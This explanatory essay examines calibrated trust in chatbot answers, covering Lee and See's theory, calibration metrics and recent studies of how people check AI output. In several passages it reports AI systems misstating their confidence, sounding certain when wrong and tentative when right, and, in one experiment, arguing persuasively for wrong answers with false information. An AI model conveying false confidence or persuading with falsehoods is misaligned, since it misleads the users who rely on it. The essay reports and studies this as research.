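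For code, Anthropic suggests asking a fresh copy of the model to check the work against a written plan, including whether it meets every requirement and whether tests cover the special cases the plan lists. This gives the reviewer specific things to look for. It may still miss a condition that the plan leaves out, so someone who knows the work should read the plan first.

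## What calibrated trust means and how it is measured

Nobody can check every answer in these ways, so people have to judge which ones they can use without checking. They judge well if their trust is calibrated, meaning they expect a chatbot to be right about as often as it actually is on each kind of task.

### Lee and See's theory

Engineers worked out the idea of calibrated trust for autopilots and factory controls. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on why people rely on automatic systems too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

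Lee and See define trust as the attitude that a machine will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Three properties determine whether that trust is appropriate.

- *Calibration* is how closely trust matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capability and leads to misuse. Undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, falls short of it and leads to disuse.
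- *Resolution* is how much trust changes when capability changes. It is poor if a large difference in capability makes only a small difference to trust.
- *Specificity* is how narrowly trust attaches to its object. With high functional specificity, a person trusts particular functions instead of the whole system. With high temporal specificity, trust follows the system's ups and downs from moment to moment.

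The table shows how often a chatbot is right on three tasks and how often four people expect it to be right. All the numbers are invented.

| Task | Chatbot is right | Calibrated person | Person who is right only on average | Person who overtrusts | Person who undertrusts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday facts | 98% | 97% | 80% | 99% | 75% |
| This week's news | 90% | 88% | 80% | 97% | 65% |
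| References to obscure papers | 52% | 55% | 80% | 94% | 30% |

The person who expects 80% everywhere is exactly right on average, but will doubt good answers about everyday facts and accept bad references. The person who undertrusts is more than 20 points too low on every task but has good resolution, and could correct this by raising all three expectations by a similar amount. Someone whose trust had high temporal specificity would expect less of the chatbot's news answers on a day when its web search stopped working.

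Lee and See also write that people may base their trust on what they know about how a system has performed, how it works, or what its designers built it to do. A user who knows something about how chatbots work, such as that they often invent references when they can't search the web, can be wary before seeing a false reference. A user who goes only by past performance has to notice some errors first.

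A trusting nature doesn't necessarily lead to overtrust. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for the others. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do.

### Trusting little and relying heavily

Someone may doubt an answer and still act on it, like the woman with a tax return due at midnight. People can also trust a tool and not use it. A bookkeeper may be sure that a chatbot can add a column of figures but use the spreadsheet that is already open. Lee and See give similar reasons for not using trusted automation, such as having too little time to switch it on or finding that it takes more effort than it saves.

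Whether people take a chatbot's answer also depends on their confidence in themselves. Someone who thinks a chatbot is right 80% of the time has good reason to take its answer if they expect to be right 60% of the time alone, and to keep their own if they expect to be right 95% of the time. They trust the chatbot equally in both cases, but a researcher who recorded only whether they took its answer would conclude that their trust had changed.

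### Two people who check equally often

Suppose Asha and Ben get the same 100 chatbot answers, 10 of which are wrong. Each checks 30 of them, using a method that always catches errors, and accepts the other 70.

| | Asha | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Answers checked | 30 | 30 |
| Wrong answers caught | 8 | 3 |
| Right answers checked | 22 | 27 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 2 | 7 |
| Share of unchecked answers that are right | 68/70, about 97% | 63/70, 90% |

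Ben did no better than if he had picked 30 answers at random, since a random 30% of the answers contains three of the ten errors on average. Asha was probably not just lucky, because a random pick of 30 would include eight or more of the errors less than once in a thousand tries.

Asha and Ben may both correctly expect the chatbot to be right 90% of the time. But Asha also trusts some answers more than others, so she checks the ones likely to be wrong. Even if a check caught an error only 80% of the time, she would accept 3.6 wrong answers on average, while Ben would accept 7.6.

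### Comparing confidence with accuracy

The most direct way to measure calibration is to ask people how likely each answer is to be right and then see how many are. Researchers often summarise the result with two statistics. For the *expected calibration error* (ECE), they group the answers by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right:

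ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) · |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

Here *n*ₘ is the number of answers in group *m* and *N* is the total. An ECE of 0 means confidence matches accuracy in every group.

The *area under the curve* (AUC) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties usually counting as half. Confidence assigned at random gives an AUC of about 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

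Suppose that, before checking, Asha gives each of the 30 answers she doubts a 73% chance of being right and each of the other 70 a 97% chance. Ben gives all 100 answers a 90% chance. Both have an ECE of almost 0, but Asha's AUC is about 0.78, while Ben's is 0.5. Asha's is higher because, across all pairs of one right and one wrong answer, she gives the right answer more confidence in 60% and both answers the same confidence in another 35%. But AUC ignores the overall level of confidence, so if Asha lowered all her estimates by 30 percentage points, her AUC would stay the same even though she would now badly undertrust the answers.

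Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, used both statistics to compare people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. The model's confidence is a probability that the researchers took from its internal calculations, which users normally don't see. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

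| Model | Type of question | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of people's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | Short trivia answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, while the models' internal probabilities did much better. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the *discrimination gap*. They also found a *calibration gap*, meaning that people's confidence had a much higher expected calibration error (ECE) than the models' confidence. On the multiple-choice questions, the calibration gap was mainly due to people overestimating the models' accuracy.

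The choice of questions probably made the overestimation look worse. The researchers picked questions to cover low and high model confidence about equally, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. Someone who knew roughly how often a model is right on ordinary questions would have overestimated it here. The choice of questions doesn't explain the low AUC, however, because including many doubtful answers should make it easier to tell those answers from the rest.

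In a second experiment, another 179 people saw explanations of different lengths that expressed low, medium or high confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. When the researchers analysed only cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, both gaps narrowed.

Participants could better tell which answers were doubtful, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve because they didn't know what to replace the doubtful ones with. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when participants overrode a model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Well-calibrated trust helps people decide which answers to check, but they also need a reliable way to check them. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no better at judging the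 model's answers on it.

A model's internal confidence is also an imperfect guide to whether its answers are right. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that, on realistic factual questions, confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUC that is usually between 0.70 and 0.85. In one of the paper's examples, a model that cut its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers would also withhold more than half of its right answers. Showing users the model's confidence would therefore help them, but many wrong answers would still have confidence as high as right ones.

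### Newer evidence on confidence

Steyvers and colleagues used models that are now old. In the 2026 experiment on uncertainty displays, Villavicencio and colleagues found that people were more confident in GPT-4o-mini's medical answers when it was right than when it was wrong, whichever display they saw. Participants could open links and search the web, so checking may explain some of the difference.

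In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) tested whether seeing a model's reasoning helps people judge how well they are doing. They gave 559 people ten logic problems from a law school admission test, with help from a model that got five of the ten right. One group saw only the model's answers, another also saw a summary of its reasoning, and a third saw the full reasoning first and had to press a button to see the answer.

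All three groups substantially overestimated how many problems they had solved. The summaries made people trust the model more but did not improve their scores. People who saw the full reasoning scored worse and overestimated themselves the most, but they also used a different model, gpt-oss-20b instead of GPT-5. The researchers chose problems on which the two models performed equally well, though the models' reasoning could still have differed in quality.

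This study measured people's confidence in their own results rather than in the model's answers. The two are easy to confuse because someone who copies a wrong answer and believes it will overrate both the model and themselves. An earlier study with the same kind of problem, described by WBUR (2026), shows that people can misjudge their own results even when using AI is a good decision for them. People who used AI scored three points higher out of 20 than people who did not, but overestimated their scores by four points on average.

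Confidence ratings also don't measure what people would do with an answer. *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) points out that calibration error doesn't account for how risky a task is. Confidence of 90% may be enough for a pub quiz but too low for a drug dose.

### Counting accepted answers

Researchers can instead measure how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. Suppose Asha and Ben both accept every right answer, including those they checked, but Asha accepts 20% of the wrong answers and Ben accepts 70%. Overreliance raises the rate for wrong answers, and underreliance lowers the rate for right ones. Their overall rates of agreement would be much closer, at 92% for Asha and 97% for Ben, and might even make Ben look better.

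Kim and colleagues counted the two kinds of answer separately in their experiment with explanations and sources. Their results also show a weakness of the method, since people can agree with an AI without relying on it. They chose questions that most people get wrong, so some participants who gave the AI's wrong answer would have given it without the AI.

Researchers also can't tell from these counts why someone rejected an answer. The person may have distrusted the chatbot, known the answer already or looked it up. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) note that researchers often measure both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance by counting how often people follow an AI, although the two are different.

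### Recording a change of mind

To tell whether a person relied on the AI or would have given the same answer anyway, researchers can ask for the person's own answer before showing them the AI's. A person who then switches from wrong to right has gained from the advice, and one who switches from right to wrong has relied on it too much. When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how much weight the person gave the advice by how far they moved toward it. Someone who first guesses 200, is told 300 and settles on 250 has moved halfway.

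*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes an experiment in which human and AI advisers tried to change people's answers. A helpful track record made the AI advisers more persuasive but not the human ones. The advantage of arguing for the correct answer was clearest for human advisers.

Trusting an AI more after it has given good advice is a form of calibration. But people can't tell from a good record whether the next answer is right, and those who go by the record may pay less attention to the argument in front of them. The AI's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers', and their length may have made them more convincing, as it did in a study by Steyvers and colleagues.

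A change of mind can show reliance only when the person and the AI disagree at first. The method also makes people commit to an answer first, which most chatbot users never do. Someone who has just written down "Brazil" may be less willing to accept a different answer than someone who simply asked.

### When nobody knows the right answer

All of these measures require researchers to know which answers are right, but a right answer can still address the wrong question. In an example from Benk and Sokol, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail as a storm approaches, and an AI tool correctly says that the left path is shorter. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The hiker's trust was well placed because the answer was correct, but the length of the path was the wrong thing to ask about. Waiting or turning back might have been better than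 taking either path.

Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems, where people know the options and what counts as success. They object to applying it to open-ended decisions, where the goals may be unclear and the AI may change what the user wants. Someone who asks whether to change careers can't later look up the correct answer, but they can still calibrate their trust in the factual claims behind the advice, such as the usual salary or the length of the training.

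### Whether checking rules out trust

Some philosophers would say that a person who checks an answer doesn't trust it. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen compares walking on firm ground with crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes. People trust firm ground when they walk on it without thinking about it. In the muddy field they examine the ground before each step, so when they put their weight on it, they rely on it without trusting it. By this standard, "trust but verify" is advice about how to rely on something.

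*Caveat Usor* (2023) agrees that actively searching for faults is incompatible with trust, but argues that trust should come with *vigilance*, a readiness to start questioning when something seems wrong. It also allows for trust in a single domain, so a person can stop questioning a chatbot's grammar but still question what it says about law. Vigilance works less well for chatbots than for many other tools, because a false answer often shows no sign of being wrong.

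People can also check first and trust later. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* describes an account by Ferrario, Loi and Viganò in which a person has the fullest kind of trust in something when they have assessed it successfully and are willing to rely on it without assessing it further. Someone trusts a chatbot in this sense if they check its unit conversions for a month, find no errors and then stop checking.

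Nguyen's account also allows some checking. Nguyen treats trust as a general disposition not to question, which comes in degrees and can persist despite an occasional doubt. Nguyen presents this as one form of trust among several, so it doesn't rule out Lee and See's definition of trust as an expectation.

Calibration still makes sense if trust means not checking. Asha and Ben then each trust only the 70 answers they leave unchecked, and their calibration depends on which answers those are. About 97% of the answers Asha trusts are right, compared with 90% of Ben's.

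### Whether one figure can describe reliability

Another objection is that trust can't match a chatbot's reliability if no single figure describes that reliability. Even for a person, an average can hide large differences between types of question. The human who took the test in *ConfidenceBench* (2026) got 70.5% of the questions right overall, but 92% of the spatial ones and 28% of those designed to be unknowable. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), the models' stated confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy 79%, but the gap grew as the questions got harder. A user who subtracted nine points from every confidence figure would still overestimate the models' accuracy on hard questions.

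*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that two models that are each right 90% of the time are not interchangeable if only one expresses confidence that matches its accuracy. Users of the calibrated model can tell which answers most need checking.

Lee and See say trust should be specific, matching how reliable the system is at a particular function, so a person needs several expectations instead of one. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) offers a practical way to form them, which is to group a model's outputs by their stated confidence and then estimate each group's accuracy from a representative sample. The method doesn't assume the stated confidence is accurate, which is sensible because one model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by almost 60 percentage points. A user could do something similar by checking a few answers of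 each kind, such as recipes, tax rules and references.

This works only if the groups are neither too broad nor too narrow. "Health questions" is too broad because it covers both the symptoms of a cold and rare drug interactions. A very narrow group may contain too few answers to learn from. Even ten correct answers in a row are limited evidence, since a chatbot that is wrong a quarter of the time would produce such a run about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰).

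## Whether these habits show calibrated trust

People who ask for sources, open links and query doubtful answers seem to have learned how far to trust a chatbot. The argument for that conclusion has four steps:

1. People notice that some answers are wrong.
2. They respond by checking more where an error is likely or would be costly.
3. Their checks find the errors.
4. Their trust therefore comes to match how reliable the chatbot is on each kind of task.

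Each step depends on the ones before it. People who miss most errors can't know where errors are likely, and every wrong answer that passes their checks makes the chatbot seem more reliable than it is.

### Whether people notice errors

Many users have noticed errors in AI answers. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes interviews that an AI conducted with 80,508 Claude users in December 2025. Unreliability was the most common worry, raised by 27%. Anthropic found at least one substantive mention of unreliability getting in the way of good decisions in 37% of interviews, mostly from people who had experienced the problem themselves. The AI asked everyone how AI could go wrong, so the figures don't show how often people think of such errors unprompted.

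People can learn only from the errors they catch. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's answers are wrong and a user catches 30% of those errors. After 200 answers, she has noticed 6 errors and missed 14. If she goes by experience, she will expect the chatbot to be right 97% of the time, when the true rate is 90%.

People also catch a larger share of errors in some subjects than in others, so experience can mislead them about where the chatbot is weakest. The numbers in this table are invented.

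| | Her own field | An unfamiliar field |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong answers | 5 | 15 |
| Share of wrong answers she catches | 80% | 20% |
| Errors she sees | 4 | 3 |

Suppose a chatbot is wrong three times as often in a field the user doesn't know as in one she knows, but she notices fewer errors in the unfamiliar field. If she checks more where she has noticed more errors, she will check the familiar field more, even though errors are more common in the other.

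She could avoid this by picking some answers at random and checking them as thoroughly as she can. If 4 of 40 were wrong, 10% would be a fair estimate, though the true rate could easily be 3% or 20%. People normally check the answers that seem odd or important, which is sensible for catching errors but doesn't give a good estimate of how many there are.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* tested what people learn when nobody tells them the right answer. Undergraduates answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation,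 and others got no feedback. The table shows how often participants adopted the model's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Model had been right four times | Model had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| First, with feedback | 95% | 61% |
| Second, without feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Third, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Third, without feedback | 38% | 48% |

(The rates in the third experiment are lower because the last question was one that each participant had answered correctly and confidently.)

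When participants got feedback, they followed a model with a bad record less often, but the model's record made no significant difference without feedback. Participants mostly accepted the model's answers from the start and grew warier only when feedback showed them its mistakes.

However, the researchers excluded anyone who consulted outside sources, which people ordinarily use to find out whether a chatbot was right. The result is therefore worrying mainly for answers that people leave unchecked. The researchers also allowed the model to use false information to persuade, which made the study a harsher test than ordinary chatbot use.

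Participants also had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones without feedback. In the first conversation of the first two experiments, when the model disagreed with them, it persuaded 84% of them if it argued for the right answer and 57% if it argued for the wrong one. Participants already felt confident about the questions in those conversations, so they probably knew enough to resist some bad arguments. In the second experiment, they also noticed a difference in reliability, rating the model that had always been right as making fewer mistakes, but they still followed both models equally often in the end.

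### Whether people check where errors are likely

People can tell that a medical question matters more than a trivia question without noticing any errors in the answers, and they do seem to adjust to the stakes. *AI Versus Accuracy?* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2026) describes interviews with 20 people who get news from AI. They used chatbots to orient themselves on a topic but still went to authoritative outlets for deeper research or high-stakes stories.

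Some people respond to errors by no longer using a chatbot for certain tasks. In *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), 22 participants had stopped using a language model for particular tasks while continuing to use it for others. Counting how often people check answers does not capture this response, though it may be the best sign that someone's trust differs between tasks. It may also reflect annoyance, because participants sometimes stopped using the model for tasks it could have done.

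Checking the answers that matter most is different from checking the ones most likely to be wrong. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are wrong, with the errors spread evenly across important and unimportant answers, and a user thoroughly checks the 20 that matter most. She will find about 2 errors, as many as if she had checked 20 at random. She has still used her time well, because those errors would have done the most harm. But her choice shows only that she knows what matters to her, since someone with no idea how reliable the chatbot is could have chosen the same answers.

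Evidence that people check more when an answer is likely to be wrong is weaker. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people were no more likely to look outside AI tools when the chatbot was wrong. Villavicencio and colleagues likewise found that participants who saw no uncertainty information showed no significant difference in checking between right and wrong answers. Yet these participants agreed with about 83% of the AI's right answers and only 52% of its wrong ones. They may have learned something from their checks, or the wrong answers may have sounded less convincing. Either way, they could partly tell right answers from wrong ones, even though they didn't know in advance which to check.

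People may still be able to judge which kinds of questions chatbots tend to get wrong. Neither experiment could test this, because one used only general-knowledge questions and the other only hard medical ones. A person who knows that chatbots without web search often invent references but rarely get a famous date wrong had no chance to use that knowledge.

Knowing more about AI may not always lead to more checking. In a study described in *Beyond checking* (Wei and Shang, 2026), college students who understood how language models work reported more fact-checking, while those with some kinds of confidence in using AI reported less. These are self-reported correlations, but they suggest that experience can make people more careful or more complacent, depending on what they take from it.

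### Whether the checks find the errors

Wei and Shang reviewed research on how university students check and use AI answers. They distinguish whether a student checks at all, how good the method is, whether the check reaches a justified conclusion, and whether the student then accepts good answers and rejects bad ones. Of the 14 studies they examined most closely, none measured both whether checks succeeded and whether students' later reliance matched the quality of the answers. Their search was targeted and not exhaustive, so such a study may exist. Inferring calibrated trust from checking habits requires evidence that successful checks lead to appropriate reliance, but researchers have mostly measured the two separately.

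One study that Wei and Shang describe shows that checks can fail. Fifteen students thought aloud while doing two tasks that contained plausible falsehoods from ChatGPT. Seven got the first task wrong even though they had questioned the chatbot or consulted other sources. With only 15 students, the true failure rate on that task could be anywhere from about 25% to 70%. The study also used GPT-3.5 in late 2023, and the researchers chose falsehoods that were hard to spot, so it is weak evidence of how often checks fail in ordinary use.

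A quick check tends to catch the errors people were most likely to notice anyway. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models checking as starting with obvious mistakes and taking more effort as it moves on to recalculating results or consulting an expert. If people usually stop early, they will miss the convincing errors.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that 83.1% of the novices who had models tried to verify the answers, yet many still scored below the models alone. They were also overconfident, averaging a score of about 45% when they said they were completely sure of an answer.

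This doesn't mean the novices trusted the models too much, since those who deferred more tended to score higher. Some of the others may have rejected right answers. The models also helped them judge their own work, as novices with only the internet scored about 35% when completely sure. But someone who checks often and rejects right answers is no better calibrated than someone who accepts wrong ones after checking.

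People may also feel surer after checking than they should. In Villavicencio and colleagues' study, participants who were given no uncertainty information answered 53% of the questions correctly when the AI was wrong, close to what guessing would achieve on yes-or-no questions, and 82% when it was right. Yet their average confidence in their final answers was only slightly lower when the AI was wrong (4.1 out of 5) than when it was right (4.5). These averages include people who did not check, so the overconfidence can't be attributed to checking alone.

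### Whether trust comes to match reliability

People can learn quickly how far to trust an AI if they get good feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to judge, 50 times each, whether an AI had correctly named the most common colour of dots on a screen. There were equal numbers of dots in each colour, so the only useful clue was the AI's stated confidence. Participants found out immediately whether they had judged correctly.

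One group worked with an overconfident AI. They accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten rounds but only 19% in the last ten, and the share of their judgments that were correct rose from 55% to 87%. Groups with a well-calibrated or underconfident AI improved about as much. People found it much harder to learn that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, and 44% of the group who faced this pattern had not learned it by the end.

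The AI's confidence was so informative that a perfect judge could have been right 97% of the time, and the feedback was immediate. Chatbot users seldom have these advantages. Someone who asks about a historical event or a career change may never find out whether the answer was right.

People often report the same expectations of an AI even after learning whether its answer was right. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each answer, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of cases, their estimate stayed exactly the same.

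Leaving an estimate unchanged can be reasonable. Suppose a person thinks the AI is right 80% of the time and gives that belief the weight of ten earlier answers, a default the researchers used for some participants. One more right answer should raise the estimate only to 82%, and someone who thinks in round numbers will still say 80%. A wrong answer should lower it to 73%, a change that rounding is less likely to hide. Biswas and colleagues point out that people may report the same estimate even after changing their minds slightly. People who changed their estimates did so by about as much as the evidence warranted on average, but that average excludes those who should have changed their estimates and didn't.

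Studies of real use show less learning. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (Zheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) analysed 315 conversations in which 182 students used ChatGPT-4 for short science and economics quizzes in autumn 2023. Students ignored correct, relevant help and got the question wrong in 46 conversations, but followed wrong help and got it wrong in only 13. The researchers conclude that students did not rely on AI too much.

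The counts look different after adjusting for how often ChatGPT was right. It gave correct, relevant help in 212 conversations, and students ignored it and failed in 22% of those cases. It gave wrong help in 56, and students followed it and failed in 23% of them. Overall, students followed 62% of the correct, relevant answers and 54% of the wrong ones, a gap that could be due to chance, so they seem to have had little idea which answers to follow. Few of those who used ChatGPT more than once settled into using it well, though they had only half an hour to learn an unfamiliar tool. GPT-4o did most of the labelling, so the counts contain some errors.

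Longer use of AI may not make people's trust better calibrated. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), which questioned people in three waves, suggests that their trust in AI for complex technical tasks may have grown beyond their ability to verify the results. The same people drew clear lines about when using AI counted as cheating, but that is a judgment about rules rather than accuracy.

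The chatbot's reliability also keeps changing. A user whose trust fitted GPT-4o perfectly would have badly underrated gpt-5-thinking, which made far fewer major errors.

### The habits as real learning

The evidence that people are really learning comes from changes in how they work. Some of the people Anthropic interviewed about checking adopted new routines after missing an error, and most of Zhou's students came to doubt answers that merely sounded convincing. Ryser and colleagues treat trust as a process in which each experience shapes the next judgment, so calibration can improve even if it is poor at a given moment.

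The lawyers in the survey of 81,000 Claude users fit this account. Nearly half had run into AI's unreliability themselves, yet lawyers also reported the highest rate of actual benefits for decision-making. They may have learned which work to give it. (Lawyers may also simply use AI for more decisions, and so see more of both.)

If people are learning from experience, their trust should be best calibrated where feedback is quick and clear. A programmer finds out within seconds whether code runs, and a cook within an hour whether a recipe works. People should learn much less about a chatbot's accuracy on history or nutrition, where mistakes can stay hidden for years. Researchers could test this by comparing the same people's expectations for each kind of task with the chatbot's measured accuracy. If their expectations were no more accurate for code than for history, they would be learning very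 little from experience.

### The habits as reassurance

People can also check an answer mainly to feel comfortable using it when they already want to. Asking "are you sure?" takes seconds, and the usual reply is a longer version of the same answer. A list of respectable sources can be similarly reassuring even if the person opens none of them. Some of the news users that CJR describes scanned citations for names such as CNN or the *New York Times*. One called trust "a transitive property", meaning that because they trusted CNN, they could trust an AI answer that cited it. This reasoning fails when the chatbot misquotes the source, an error they could catch by opening the link.

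On this account, people choose checks based on how easy they are rather than how much they reveal. That would explain why people often ask a model to check its own answer even though this adds little evidence, and why people in experiments become more confident without becoming much more accurate.

Finding no errors doesn't show that a check was mere reassurance. If 5% of answers are wrong, someone who perfectly checks 30 random answers still has about a 21% chance of finding no errors (0.95³⁰). It is more useful to ask whether the check could have changed the person's mind. Searching a paper for a suspicious figure could have, but reading the names of the sources under an answer rarely could unless one was obviously unsuitable.

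Someone looking for reassurance can also learn something by accident, as the Copilot user did when they opened the SAGE & THYME link and began to doubt the answer.

### When not checking is reasonable

People who check little may have judged, correctly, that checking isn't worth the trouble. All 20 news users described by CJR preferred AI to going directly to a publisher. Nick Hagar of Northwestern University, who presented the research, said they knew the answers weren't perfect but found the convenience worth it for most purposes. In a separate study, 53 people gave similar reasons, such as being able to ask for just the information they wanted. Neither group is large or representative, but people who knowingly accept some errors differ from users who are fooled by fluent text.

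Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how low an error rate has to be before checking stops paying. Let *q* be the chance that a piece of AI work contains an error and *κ* the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there. The first minute of checking then finds one with a chance of about *q*/*κ*. Finding it saves the later cost of the error, *c*, minus the cost of fixing it now, *R*. That first minute is worth spending only if (*q*/*κ*)·(*c* − *R*) is more than one minute, or

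*q* > *κ* / (*c* − *R*)

In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 to fix and 600 to sort out if it gets through. Checking saves time on average if more than 0.85% of the work contains an error. If a missed error takes only an hour to sort out, the threshold rises to 10%, so someone using a chatbot that is wrong one time in ten could reasonably check nothing.

The error rate is hard to know. To be 95% confident that it is below 0.85%, a person would need to check 352 pieces of work of the same kind and find no errors. For the 10% threshold, 29 would be enough. A person who has never checked can't tell from experience whether the error rate is below either threshold. Published tests help, but error rates differ so much between kinds of question that an average may not apply to a particular kind.

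The news users have the same problem. They may know that answers are "not perfect" without knowing whether the error rate is one in 100 or one in five. A reader might accept the first rate but not the second, and would need to know which one applied to make an informed choice.

Underestimating the error rate also wastes more time than overestimating it. In Lijo's example, if errors are common enough, a worker who thinks they are ten times rarer than they are loses about 33 minutes per task on average, including time lost later to missed errors. This worker looks faster until the errors are found. A worker who thinks errors are ten times more common than they are loses about 7 minutes to needless checking.

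Lijo tested part of this on an AI reviewer, not on people. When the reviewer was told that errors in some financial briefs were ten times rarer than they really were, it checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, instead of none. People might be less influenced by a stated error rate, but they would face the same trade-off between the effort of checking and the risk of missing errors.

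Whether someone checks an answer therefore doesn't by itself show whether their trust is well calibrated. It is sound to skip the check because a mistake would waste only two minutes, but not because the answer reads well, even if the answer turns out to be right.

### Who should carry the burden

Most of F-Secure's respondents thought checking was their own responsibility, but many users resent the work. One person Anthropic interviewed said that an assistant that sounds sure but is often wrong creates "a permanent 'fact-check tax'". Of all the interviewees, 18% worried that AI's time savings were illusory, partly because verifying answers takes effort, and nearly all of those who did were speaking from experience. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* concludes that people get the promised efficiency of these tools only after doing the checking.

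The case for leaving the job to users is that they know things the developer doesn't. The woman in Leeds knows how much she made on her shares, when her tax is due and what a mistake would cost her, so no chatbot can decide for her how certain she needs to be.

But a developer can test the chatbot on thousands of tax questions to measure how often it gets them wrong, and she can't. The developer can also do work once that saves effort for many users. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) makes this argument about scientific papers. An author only has to make a paper easy to check once, while every reader of an unclear paper has to work out the argument again. A change that saved one minute on each of a million checks of chatbot answers would save nearly 17,000 hours.

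The burden of checking also falls unequally on users. *Alignment Debt* (2025) notes that answers are systematically less dependable where a model's training data has gaps. People whose country or language appears less in that data must check more to get answers of the same quality, and may have fewer good sources to check against.

Making models more accurate may not be enough to reduce the errors people miss. In Lijo's model, a worker who checks sensibly responds to a better AI by checking less, so the work gets faster but about as many errors get through, until the AI is good enough to need no checking. In the same model, making errors easier to find reduces both the number that get through and the total time lost to them. Yet *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), which tested seven models, found that larger models and further training greatly improved accuracy without making the models'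 explanations any more useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Adding relevant information from outside the model made the explanations more useful, but rewording them or adding well-calibrated expressions of confidence did not.

Developers have accepted part of the responsibility in writing. In its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to express uncertainty when that should affect what the user does. Anthropic, in its constitution for Claude, asks the model to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, and accepts the kinds of reliance a person would endorse on reflection. By that standard, relying on a chatbot for a quick news summary can be healthy if the reader would still be content to do so after learning how often it is wrong.

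AI systems have fallen short of these aims. CJR reports that researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center found AI systems sounding certain when they were wrong and tentative when they were right. Users who check only the answers that sound tentative will therefore check correct answers and miss errors.

A sensible division of responsibility would have developers report error rates for different kinds of question and point out the parts of an answer most likely to be wrong, while users decide which mistakes they can accept. A general warning that chatbots make mistakes doesn't help the woman in Leeds decide which figures to doubt, but a note that tax rates may have changed since the model's training would lead her to the one page she needs to read.
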